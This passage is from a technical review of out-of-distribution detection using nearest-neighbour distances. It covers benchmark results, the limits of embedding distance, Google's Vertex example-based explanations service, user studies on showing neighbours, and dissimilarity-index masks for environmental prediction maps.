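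On ImageNet, the leading scores now use the network's activations and class scores rather than neighbours. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a version of the energy score that limits extreme activations by a measure of overall activation strength. With a ResNet-50, its average FPR95 was 17%, compared with 55% for Sun and colleagues' neighbour score on the same kind of network with ordinary training and 38% with contrastive training. Normalisation removes roughly this information about activation strength, so some of the improvement may come from restoring it. Hassan and colleagues report that their multiplier also improves neighbour distance, and that its gains on near-OOD images are small.

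Compact classes may not always help. Ray tested CenterLoss, a training method that pulls each example towards the centre of its class, and found that it lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937 while slightly raising classification accuracy. According to Ray, very tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the pattern of variation that Mahalanobis distance depends on. The drop was only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs of the CenterLoss version, and Ray did not repeat the comparison with neighbour distance. Still, the result is a reason to test a new training loss on unfamiliar inputs before assuming that better accuracy means better detection.

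### Tests on satellite images, plankton, reefs and crystals

Most of these benchmarks take unfamiliar images from a different dataset, which makes them easier to detect than many of the unfamiliar inputs a deployed model receives. Results from other fields vary widely. *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023) reports that neighbour distance beat softmax confidence by a large margin on remote-sensing images. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), the best method depended on how unusual the images were. Energy and related scores did well on near-OOD images but were less dependable on far-OOD ones, so a survey team that wants to find both new species (near-OOD) and stray debris (far-OOD) may need more than one score.

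Images from a coral survey can differ greatly from the training data even when they contain no new classes, a kind of change that these tests leave out. *Quantification in-the-wild* (2015) includes a benchmark of photographs from Caribbean reefs, each cut into 30 patches for a classifier to label. The classifier's ability to recognise the nine most common classes varied greatly from site to site, which indicates that the same class looks different on different reefs. The benchmark is for estimating how common each class is, not for flagging single images, so it doesn't show whether neighbour distance would help.

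The most discouraging results come from materials science. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on neural networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness or refractive index. They trained each network without certain groups of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, then checked whether the detectors could pick out the missing group. Across 264 combinations of task, network and missing group, the distance to the 20th-nearest neighbour had a mean AUROC of 0.512. The best detector, which used cosine similarity to the nearest training example, reached 0.531, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

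### Embeddings that lose what is new

To find out why the detectors failed, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same embeddings, with labels showing which materials belonged to the missing group. This method is useful for diagnosis but can't serve as a monitor, because it requires examples of the inputs that a monitor is supposed to discover. On refractive index and one measure of stiffness, the classifier averaged about 0.60 and came close to 1.0 in some cases, while the detectors averaged 0.52. The embeddings therefore contained some information distinguishing the missing group that the detectors failed to use.

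On the other three tasks, the classifier also scored about 0.50. Even when the missing materials had a clearly different chemical composition, it could not detect the difference from the embeddings. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict some properties from coarse features, such as density and average bond stiffness, without keeping the finer details. If that is right, no choice of distance or $k$ would help, and fixing the problem would require a different embedding.

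Image classifiers can have the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5. Neighbour distance would have the same difficulty, because the dogs' embeddings would be close to those of cats in the training data. The QR code in the parcel email went unnoticed in a similar way.

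Embeddings can also contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs but obscure it with directions that don't help. Li and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet improved by more than 10 points of AUROC, on average, when they kept only the directions most useful for a particular set of unfamiliar images. But directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others, and a monitoring team doesn't know in advance which set it will face. CANARY is designed to choose its directions from the training data alone.

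The underlying difficulty is that distances between points tend to become nearly equal, relative to their size, as the number of dimensions grows. This effect is called distance concentration. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term for each dimension. If the terms are independent and similar in size, the sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions $n$, but its random variation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. For points with independent, normally distributed coordinates, the typical variation in the distance between two points is about 23% of the average distance in 10 dimensions and about 2% in 1,024, the length of Kuan and Mueller's Swin Transformer embeddings.

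An unfamiliar input can be hard to detect when the data has many dimensions. Suppose each dimension adds 1 to the squared distance on average, and an unfamiliar input differs in a single dimension by enough to add 25. With 10 dimensions, ordinary squared distances are around 10 and typically vary by about 4.5, so the extra 25 stands out. With 1,000 dimensions, they are around 1,000 and typically vary by about 45, so the extra 25 falls within the normal variation.

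Trained embeddings suffer less from this problem because their dimensions are far from independent, and much of their variation follows a few directions related to the classes. This is why neighbour distance works even with 2,048 dimensions, but also why it works best for novel inputs that differ from the training data along those directions.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show that some unfamiliar inputs cannot be detected by measuring how far their embeddings are from the training embeddings. They conclude that the whole approach is misconceived, arguing that this distance cannot reliably show whether an input came from a different source and that minor improvements won't fix this. The distance score is still useful for other unfamiliar inputs, since it caught 89% of the texture images on ImageNet at a 5% false-alarm rate. A team could add a second embedding from a more general model,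 which might keep the details that the deployed model drops, but distances in that embedding would be less closely tied to what the deployed model can handle.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many of a model's mistakes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by simulating such a detector. They combined three standard image datasets with 27 collections of unfamiliar images, including new classes, blurred or brightened pictures, and images altered to fool the network. Because they knew where each image came from, they could reject every unfamiliar one and accept every ordinary one.

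When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, this ideal detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

The altered images also make "unfamiliar" hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs step by step. The network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious step at which the photographs stopped being ordinary. The researchers recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it rejects, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. They tested six monitors, none of which used neighbour distance, and the monitors' relative performance depended on whether they were judged this way or by how well they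 detected unfamiliar inputs.

They also suggest leaving misclassified training examples out of the reference data, since an input that resembles a known mistake shouldn't count as safe. In a simple monitor that draws boxes around the training embeddings, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were real. CANARY uses the same idea.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested Sun and colleagues' score on radar images of vehicles. They trained four classifiers on simulated images with heavy random noise added, and set the threshold to flag 1% of such images. When they removed the noise, the score flagged between 48% and 92% of the clean simulated images, depending on the classifier. The classifiers still labelled 92% to 98% of the flagged images correctly,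 so a monitoring team that treated every flag as a probable error would have discarded hundreds of correct predictions.

The opposite failure, a wrong answer on an input that resembles the training data, is more dangerous because nothing draws attention to it. The drug-discovery models discussed later make such errors too. Distance is little help in detecting them, since an input can have very close neighbours in a region where two classes overlap.

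Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, monitored a model that locates the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. The model made an error on about 20% of 2,212 simulated test images. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, which compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges with the training data, flagged about 19% of the images. Only about 21% of the flagged images contained errors, so the monitor was hardly better at finding errors than picking images at random.

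A second monitor checked the model's internal features, and about 38% of its flags were real errors. With a third monitor that checked the aircraft's position and angle, the full system caught about half of all errors but unnecessarily rejected 31% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider that too many for a safety-critical system.

The results changed when the researchers damaged the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the model failed on 82% of images. The simple check on image properties caught all of these errors, while the monitor of internal features caught only about 6%. Neither monitor used neighbours, but the researchers grouped neighbour distance with the internal-feature monitor because both depend on the model's own features. Simple checks on the raw input are therefore worth keeping alongside neighbour distance.

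### Mistakes made with high confidence

Supporters of distance checks can reply that a monitor doesn't need to catch every mistake to be useful, as long as it catches some that the model makes with high confidence. Distance might catch such mistakes because, as Kuan and Mueller explain, softmax confidence mostly reflects how far an input is from the boundary between classes. An input can be far from both that boundary and all the training data, in which case the network's confidence is unjustified. Hein and colleagues' theorem describes an extreme version of this.

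The clothing experiment supports the argument. Any clothing label for a handwritten digit is wrong, so a confident one is the kind of error at issue. With the ResNet-50, softmax confidence separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of only 0.737, which means many digits received confidence as high as real clothing did. Neighbour distance scored 0.945. Its advantage was smaller with the Swin Transformer, where it scored 0.995 and softmax confidence scored 0.914.

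There is also some evidence that models make more errors on inputs far from the training data when the classes stay the same. On real radar images, Rainey and colleagues' classifiers were between 10 and 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on the others. Between 23% and 56% of the errors were on flagged images, depending on the classifier. Across 50 classifiers, however, the share of images flagged was only weakly related to accuracy, so a rise in flags would have been a poor measure of how much accuracy had fallen.

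Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in crystals. In the 153 cases where the networks' errors were larger on the missing materials, the best detector's AUROC was about 0.18 higher for each doubling of the average error. This suggests that distance is more sensitive to harmful shifts than to harmless ones. However, the relationship explained less than half of the variation between cases, and measuring the growth in error requires the correct answers.

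A distance check adds less when the model's confidence is already reliable, as CANARY's small gains over softmax showed. A direct test of the supporters' reply would count how many confident errors a distance check flags at a fixed false-alarm rate. The clothing experiment comes close to this test for inputs from new classes. When the model makes a confident mistake on a familiar kind of input, the nearest training examples are close by, so a distance check doesn't flag it.

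## Google's service that shows people the nearest training examples

A person who looks at the nearest training examples may notice mistakes that a distance check misses. Google Cloud sells a service that finds these examples, called example-based explanations, as part of Vertex AI, its platform for building and running machine-learning models. For any input, the service finds the most similar examples in a stored dataset, usually the training data.

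Google Cloud will shut down the service on 16 March 2027, along with the rest of Vertex Explainable AI, the set of tools it belongs to. Google stopped adding features to these tools on 16 March 2026. Vertex AI itself is becoming part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google suggests the open-source libraries SHAP and LIME as alternatives, but they estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction and don't retrieve training examples. A team that still wants the nearest training examples could build its own search with Vector Search, Google's tool for storing and searching embeddings, which uses the same algorithms as the service.

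### How the service finds neighbours

An engineer uploads a trained model and a file of examples, and names the layer whose output will serve as the embedding. This is often the penultimate layer, but Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends trying several layers and checking either whether the neighbours belong to the right class or whether they look sensible. The service works only with TensorFlow models that can produce an embedding, so it doesn't support decision trees or models built with tools such as PyTorch and XGBoost.

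The service then computes an embedding for every example and builds an index, which can take several hours. According to Google Cloud's *Configure example-based explanations*, the usual index sorts the embeddings into groups of about 1,000. By default, a query searches only 5% of the groups and then recalculates the distances of the best candidates more exactly. This is fast but can miss a true nearest neighbour, so users can choose to search all the groups instead.

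Engineers who write their own search settings should check the distance measure, because the default, the negative of the dot product without normalisation, favours long embeddings. For a live input at (1, 0), a training example at the same point has a distance of −1, while one at (3, 3) has a distance of −3 and so counts as nearer, even though it points in a different direction. Google recommends dividing every embedding by its length, which fixes this.

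A query returns the identifiers of the nearest examples and their distances. In Google's sample response, the nearest examples to one input are numbers 311 and 286, at distances of 383.8 and 431.4. The team has to look up the pictures and labels itself, and it needs a calibration set to know whether 383.8 is unusual. The service answers live requests but not batch jobs.

A query can also exclude some kinds of example or limit how many of one kind appear. Google's example is someone who wants to know why a model labelled a bird as a plane and doesn't want to see too many birds. These filters are useful for browsing, but the labels of the remaining examples no longer show how much the true nearest neighbours agree.

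Engineers can add examples to an index without reprocessing the ones already in it, but a deployed model keeps using its old index until they redeploy the model. If they retrain the model, they have to rebuild the whole index, because the new model gives every example a different embedding.

### A bird that looked like a plane

Google's main example comes from its announcement of the service, Sigler's *Vertex AI Example-based Explanations improve ML via explainability*. A Google team trained a classifier on photographs of birds and planes and found that it called some of the birds planes. For one of these birds, the team retrieved the most similar training images and noticed that the bird and its neighbours were all dark silhouettes. Of the 20 nearest images, 15 showed planes and five birds. Only one training image of a bird was a dark silhouette, so the model had had little chance to learn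 that a silhouette could be a bird. The team concluded that it needed more pictures of silhouetted birds.

Because 75% of the neighbours matched the model's wrong answer, an automatic check of the labels, like the one in DkNN, might well have accepted the prediction. It took a person to notice the useful clue, which was that the pictures were silhouettes. However, the team started with an image it knew the model had got wrong, whereas a reviewer monitoring live predictions would first have to recognise the bird.

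Google's documentation generalizes from this example. If the neighbours of a misclassified image come mostly from the wrong class, the training set probably has too few similar images from the right class, and the remedy is to collect more. If they come mostly from the right class, the training set had relevant examples but the model failed to learn from them, and Google suggests trying a more complex model, such as one with more layers.

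Both diagnoses need checking. Neighbours from the wrong class can also result from a poor embedding. If the network encodes little more than "dark shape", a silhouetted bird's neighbours could be mostly planes even when the training set contains plenty of silhouetted birds. Counting the silhouetted birds in the training set, as Google's team did, helps to distinguish a poor embedding from a shortage of examples.

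If the neighbours come from the right class, the next step is to check how the model classifies them. If it gets them wrong too, it has failed to learn that part of its training data. If it gets them right, the misclassified image may be just over the boundary between classes, and a bigger model might not help.

This is a vendor's demonstration, not a measured trial. Sigler doesn't report whether adding silhouetted birds fixed the error or how often the two diagnoses are correct.

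### Finding outliers and choosing what to label

Google also recommends the service for finding outliers and errors in the training data. In one of Sigler's examples, a model predicts how long a bike ride will take. One of the neighbours is a ride over a similar distance at a similar time of day and temperature, but its recorded duration looks far too long. Someone should check that record and either remove it or find an explanation missing from the data, such as a stop for a snack.

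Another use is deciding which inputs people should label. Sigler suggests asking a person to label an image if five of its ten neighbours are birds and five are planes. Google's documentation gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. If the most similar patients in the training data all had flu, the doctor can be more confident in the prediction, but if some had colds, it is worth getting a doctor's opinion.

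The silhouette example shows a weakness in this rule. In the documentation's version, all the neighbours shown are planes, so the rule would not have sent the misclassified bird for review. Mixed labels are a good sign of a borderline case, but where the training data has a gap, the neighbours can all share a label that is wrong for the input. A review queue for a live system should therefore include some inputs whose neighbours all have the same label.

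### Showing the nearest examples of other classes

Showing the closest examples of other classes alongside those of the predicted class can make such errors easier to see. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, call the closest training examples of the predicted class "nearest like neighbours" and those of the other classes "nearest unlike neighbours". For the silhouetted bird, this display would always have included some birds.

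A demonstration of the service used a network that had learned only the handwritten digits 0 to 5. The network classified an image of an 8 as a 3. The like neighbours, which were the closest training examples labelled 3, didn't look much like the image. The unlike neighbours, which had other labels, included 2s that were closer to the input than any of the 3s. Since none of the retrieved digits matched the image well, a person could conclude that it was something new.

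In a second example, the network misclassified an oddly written 5 as a 0. The closest unlike neighbours were 5s, and the input clearly resembled them, so a person could work out the correct answer. The display can therefore help people distinguish a new class from an unusual example of a known one. In both examples, another class was closer than the predicted one, which would give a trust score below 1. Unlike the score, the pictures show whether the input really looks like either class.

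The same paper describes a detector that automatically flags unfamiliar inputs using their distances to other classes. For each class other than the predicted one, the detector finds a nearby point that the network would assign to that class. It computes a score by averaging the input's distances to these points and dividing the average by the input's distance from the centre of the training data. A low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar, because unfamiliar inputs tend to be closer to the boundaries between classes.

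On the digits, this detector had an AUROC of 0.892 but an FPR95 of 44%. A team that showed neighbours only for flagged inputs would never see the unfamiliar digits that the detector missed. On CIFAR-100, its best version had an average FPR95 of 14%, compared with 53% for neighbour distance. On CIFAR-10, the detector was slightly worse than neighbour distance, at 26% compared with 24%.

Stoica and colleagues write that the display reduces over-reliance on the model, but they tested this only on their own examples and say that user studies are still needed. Digits are also an easy case, because anyone can recognise an 8 without help.

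### Whether neighbours help people judge predictions

In the experiments described earlier, neighbours helped people slightly to predict a classifier's answers but distorted their own judgement.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging result. Its 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, either judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. They first answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with a model's prediction and an explanation. For half of the questions, the explanation was the two nearest training examples, each shown with its correct answer and the model's prediction for it.

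When people saw the nearest training examples, their average accuracy rose from 61.1% to 71.1% on income questions and from 60.0% to 71.2% on biographies. The model was right on 62.5% of these questions, so people and the model did better together than either did alone. Copying the nearest example's answer would have scored 63% and 60%, respectively. When people instead saw the features behind the prediction highlighted, their accuracy was 60.6% on income and 64.4% on biographies.

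Participants seem to have benefited most from seeing the model's mistakes on similar cases. When the model was wrong about the question and both neighbours, participants answered correctly in 20 of 23 cases. When it was wrong about the question but right about both neighbours, they answered correctly in only 9 of 33. These numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The study had no group that saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the neighbours.

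Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, did include such a group, and their results were less favourable. They randomly assigned 274 participants to four groups and asked them to identify the species of bird in 12 photographs, with reference pictures to help. Participants gave an answer, saw a model's suggestion and could then change their answer. The model was right for seven of the 12 photographs. The neighbours were the two nearest training images, shown without labels.

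| Shown with the model's suggestion | Switched from a wrong answer to a correct suggestion | Kept a correct answer despite a wrong suggestion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Neighbours and features | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw neighbours followed the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their final accuracy was no better. The increase in misplaced trust was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two groups that saw neighbours and compared them with the group that saw no explanation. It probably occurred because both neighbours belonged to the species the model suggested for 10 of the 12 photographs, so they looked like evidence for the suggestion even when it was wrong. Casolin and colleagues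 cite an earlier bird study by Morrison and colleagues in which experts were especially likely to be misled in this way.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and colleagues' participants could see when the model had been wrong about similar cases, while participants in Casolin and colleagues' bird study saw only pictures. Google's service returns neither labels nor predictions, so a team that displays its results without adding them would be closer to the bird study.

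The choice of examples also matters. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. For each of 36 images, half of them misclassified, participants saw the model's answer and three training examples of the predicted class. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours. The other saw typical examples of the class, chosen by comparing them with the class's median image instead of with the input.

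Participants rated how correct each prediction was on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave wrong predictions an average of 2.83 when shown ordinary neighbours and 2.49 when shown typical examples, while correct predictions scored about 4.3 in both groups. Typical examples probably made errors more obvious because they looked less like the misclassified image. Its nearest neighbours tend to be the oddest members of the predicted class, which make the mistake look reasonable. Since both groups saw examples, the study doesn't show whether ordinary neighbours are better than no examples.

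### Results with health professionals

Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, tested the use of nearest training examples with 16 therapists, who assessed videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. Each therapist used two versions of a system that suggested an assessment and showed the features behind it. One version also had an introductory stage, in which therapists could explore similar cases from the training set and see how well the model had done on them and how far human therapists had agreed. With each version, a therapist assessed eight cases before and after seeing the model's output, which was wrong for four of them.

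Wrong output lowered the therapists' F1 score, a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, by 11 points without neighbours and by 7 points with them. The share of right decisions hardly differed, at 88.9% without neighbours and 89.6% with them. Therapists took an average of 45 seconds per assessment with neighbours and 60 without. With either version, their overall F1 score was 2 or 3 points lower after they saw the model's output than before. But half of the output was deliberately wrong, a much higher error rate than the model normally has.

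Neighbours can help much more when they usually indicate the right answer. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine readers diagnosed images of skin lesions, first without help and then with six similar images retrieved by an algorithm. Their average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The most common diagnosis among the retrieved images was right 89% of the time, so most readers would have done at least as well by always choosing it. The study shows that good neighbours can help people make a diagnosis, which is different from helping them notice that a model is wrong.

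Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) point out in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology* that the medical image that looks most similar may not show the most similar disease or severity. *Mind the gap*, a paper on image retrieval in radiology, adds that even a very similar case can mislead a doctor if its diagnosis isn't reliable.

### Similar examples are not necessarily influential ones

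The search finds training examples that the trained model represents in a similar way to the input, but these neighbours are not necessarily the reason for the prediction. An example's influence is how much the prediction would change if the model had trained without it, and even a very similar example may have had little influence.

Suppose a model predicts $y=wx$ and learns the slope $w$ from two training examples, (1, 1) and (10, 20), by minimising the squared error. Then

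$$w=\frac{1\times1+10\times20}{1^2+10^2}=\frac{201}{101}\approx1.99.$$

For a new input at $x=1$, the model predicts 1.99. The nearest training example is also at $x=1$, but removing it changes the prediction only to 2. Removing the distant example changes the prediction to 1. The distant example has almost all the influence, but a neighbour search would rank it last.

Large networks are more complicated, but the same distinction applies. Every training example helps to set weights that all predictions share. Removing one of the 15 planes near the silhouetted bird would probably change little, because the other 14 would remain. If Google's diagnosis is right, the model made the error mainly because its training data lacked silhouetted birds, and a search of that data can't retrieve the missing pictures.

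An input's nearest examples can include pictures that the model never trained on and that therefore can't have influenced it. For example, Google suggests adding labelled pictures of kites, drones and helicopters to the index of a model trained only on birds and planes, so that a search can identify these new objects.

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it and retrain the model, but retraining a large network takes a lot of computation. Influence functions, which Chen and colleagues mention as another way to choose examples, estimate the effect without retraining. For monitoring, similarity is often more useful because the aim is to find out whether the training data contained anything like the live input. A team that wants to know which training examples caused an error, and whether removing them would fix it, needs to measure influence instead.

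## Environmental maps that mask unreliable predictions

A person can look through the nearest training examples for one misclassified bird, but not for every prediction on a map that contains hundreds of thousands. For example, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, used a model trained on surveys from 703 sites to predict the number of plant species in each of 226,962 squares covering South America. For maps like this, researchers can compute a mask that hides predictions too far from the training data.

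The approach suits anything that people can measure only at some sites, such as soil carbon or forest biomass. A model learns how the measurements relate to predictors available everywhere, such as rainfall, temperature and satellite readings, and then predicts values for the unsampled places, however unusual they are. One global map of nematodes (tiny worms) includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although none of its training data came from either region. Meyer and Pebesma (2021) gave this example in *Predicting into unknown space?*, where they proposed the mask. They call the unmasked part of the map the area of applicability.

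Many of these maps come from random forests, which average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Researchers often use the spread of those predictions as a measure of uncertainty, but it can miss errors beyond the range of the training data. There, each tree repeats a value fitted near the edge of that range, so the predictions can be close together and all be wrong.

### The dissimilarity index

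A random forest has no embedding, so Meyer and Pebesma compare the predictors themselves. With raw values, rainfall in millimetres would swamp temperature in degrees, and predictors that the model hardly uses would count as much as important ones. They therefore subtract each predictor's mean, divide by its standard deviation and multiply by its importance to the model, $w_j$. One measure of importance is how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values. The weighted value of predictor $j$ is

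$$x'_j=w_j\,\frac{x_j-\bar x_j}{\sigma_j},$$

and the dissimilarity index of a new place $x$ is

$$\mathrm{DI}(x)=\frac{\min_i\lVert x'-x'_i\rVert}{\bar d}.$$

The numerator is the distance to the nearest training site, so the neighbour distance here uses $k=1$. The denominator $\bar d$ is the average distance between all pairs of training sites. An index of 0 means some training site has identical predictor values. An index of 1 means the distance to the nearest training site equals this average.

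Suppose a model predicts soil carbon from temperature and rainfall (all numbers are invented). The training sites have a mean temperature of 10 °C (standard deviation 2 °C) and mean rainfall of 800 mm (standard deviation 200 mm). Temperature has an importance of 1 and rainfall 3. The average distance between training sites is 4. Two unsampled places have the same nearest training site.

| | Temperature | Rainfall | Weighted values | Distance to site | Index |
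|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training site | 12 °C | 1,000 mm | (1, 3) | – | – |
| Warmer place | 16 °C | 1,000 mm | (3, 3) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wetter place | 12 °C | 1,400 mm | (1, 9) | 6 | 1.5 |

Each place differs from the site by two standard deviations in one predictor, so without the weights both would be equally far from it. The wetter place gets a higher index because the model relies more on rainfall.

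In Meyer and Pebesma's main example, a simulated map of Europe, weighting raised the correlation between the index and the true error from 0.62 to 0.71. The index still depends on some arbitrary choices. For example, replacing rainfall with its logarithm would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but would change the distances and could move the edge of the mask.

### A threshold from cross-validation

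In cross-validation, researchers divide the training data into groups called folds. They hold back one fold at a time, train the model on the others and measure its error on the fold they held back. Meyer and Pebesma use the same folds to learn which index values are normal, so these play the role of a calibration set. For each training site, they compute the index from the nearest site in a different fold. They then calculate a cut-off from the lower and upper quartiles of these values, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$:

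$$T=Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

This is the usual box-plot rule for outliers, where $Q_3-Q_1$ is the interquartile range. The published paper sets the threshold at the largest training value that isn't an outlier, whereas *waywiser*, a second software implementation (Mahoney, 2023), uses the cut-off itself. It also scales the data separately for each fold, which makes the threshold slightly higher.

If the quartiles in the soil example are 0.25 and 0.45, the cut-off is 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.75. The warmer place is inside the area of applicability and the wetter place is outside.

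Meyer and Pebesma changed their rule for setting the threshold before publication. Their preprint, *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), used the 95th percentile of the training values, which was 0.59 in the main example. The published rule gave 0.64. *Site‐Specific Drivers of Land‐Use Change Effects on Organic Carbon*, a more recent study of German soils, still reports a default threshold of 0.95, so anyone comparing two masks should check which rule each one used.

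The share of training sites that the box-plot rule excludes depends on the shape of the distribution of index values, whereas a percentile excludes a fixed share. The rule would exclude about 0.35% of the sites if the values followed a normal distribution, and more if a few sites were very isolated.

### Tests on simulated maps

Nobody knows the true values at unsampled places on a real map, so Meyer and Pebesma invented quantities that they could calculate for all of Europe from six climate variables. They combined 81 of these quantities with four sample sizes, from 25 to 100 sites, and drew three samples for each combination, which made 972 tests. In each test, a random forest predicted the quantity from 19 climate variables. On average, the true error was close to the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability and considerably larger outside it.

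The main example used 50 sites and a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1. Cross-validation gave a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.08. RMSE is a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors. The true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside, where the predictions had no positive correlation with the true values.

The index was much less useful for ranking places inside the area. Meyer and Pebesma used the cross-validation results to convert each index value into an expected error, but across the 972 tests these estimates explained, on average, only 21% of the variation in the true error. The tests also favoured the method, because the climate variables completely determined the quantity being predicted. In a real map, much of the error can come from influences that the predictors don't measure, and the index can't detect those.

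### Why the split changes the mask

Field sites are often clustered. Random folds then separate close neighbours, so cross-validation mostly tests whether the model can predict a site from others beside it. This keeps the errors small, but it also shortens the distances between folds, which lowers the threshold. In the soil example, random folds might give quartiles of 0.05 and 0.15 and a cut-off of 0.30. The warmer place, with its index of 0.5, would then be outside the area, even though the training data hadn't changed.

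Meyer and Pebesma tested this with 500 simulated sites in 50 clusters, using both random folds and folds that held out whole clusters.

| Folds | Cross-validation RMSE | True RMSE inside the area | Area of applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.019 | 0.022 | Small |
| Whole clusters | 0.036 | 0.046 | Much larger |

Each cross-validation error was a little too low but roughly right for its own area. Reporting a random cross-validation error for the whole map is misleading. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of a global nematode map that found an R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) of 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatially separate ones.

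However, holding out large blocks of land can make a model look worse than it is. Wadoux and colleagues showed that when the sites are spread randomly over the map, this tests the model farther from its training data than it has to predict when making the map. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing folds so that the distances from test sites to training sites match the distances from the map's squares to the training sites. In their simulations of forest biomass in the Amazon, this gave reliable error estimates for both random and clustered samples. The estimates were still too optimistic when the model had to predict a completely new region, but restricting the map to the area of applicability brought them closer to the true error.

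The choice of cross-validation folds can also affect which model looks best. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, reduced the predictors in a species map of South America from 11 to 5. With distance-matched folds, R² rose from 0.47 to 0.52. With random folds, it was 0.71 before and after, so random cross-validation would not have shown the improvement.

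*Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in Romania. It compared ordinary satellite features with embeddings from TESSERA, a model pretrained on satellite data, using a score on which guessing gets 0.21 and the maximum is 1. TESSERA scored 0.08 higher when test areas bordered training areas. With a 10 km gap between them, its lead shrank to 0.04, too small to rule out that the two performed equally.

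### One isolated sample or many

Because the index uses only the nearest training site, a place near one isolated sample can look as safe as a place surrounded by samples. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count all the training sites within the threshold distance and call this the local point density:

$$\mathrm{LPD}(x)=\#\left\{i:\frac{\lVert x'-x'_i\rVert}{\bar d}\le T\right\}.$$

In the soil example, a threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of 3. The warmer place might have only one training site within that distance, while another place with the same index has twelve. This score counts the neighbours within a fixed distance, whereas Sun and colleagues' score measures the distance to a fixed number of neighbours.

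Schumacher and colleagues compared the two measures on simulated maps of Europe, each with 100 training sites. They used cross-validation to estimate how the error changes with each measure, then checked these estimates against the true error for groups of places with similar values of that measure.

| Training sites | R² using the index | R² using local point density |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
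| Clustered | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Density was clearly better in both cases, although there were only two simulated maps and the results are averages over groups of places. On the clustered map, density also greatly overestimated the error in some areas.

On the real map of South America, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training sites. More plant surveys there could make the map more reliable. The number of similar training sites doesn't yet affect the mask, so a place with only one still counts as inside the area of applicability.

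### A test on ports and the limits of the mask

Most of this evidence comes from simulations by Meyer and her collaborators. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which uses satellite images to estimate trade at ports, tested the index on real data. The researchers randomly split a set of US ports in half 60 times, each time training the model on one half and comparing the index with the model's error at each port in the other. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if less familiar ports always had larger errors, averaged 0.25 and was positive in 56 of the 60 splits. The index therefore gave some information about real errors, but not enough to judge a single port with much confidence.

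The same study applied the index to 35 Russian ports, and none exceeded the highest value among the US ports. This suggests that the predictor values for the Russian ports resemble those for the US ports, but it can't show that the relation between satellite images and trade is the same in both countries.

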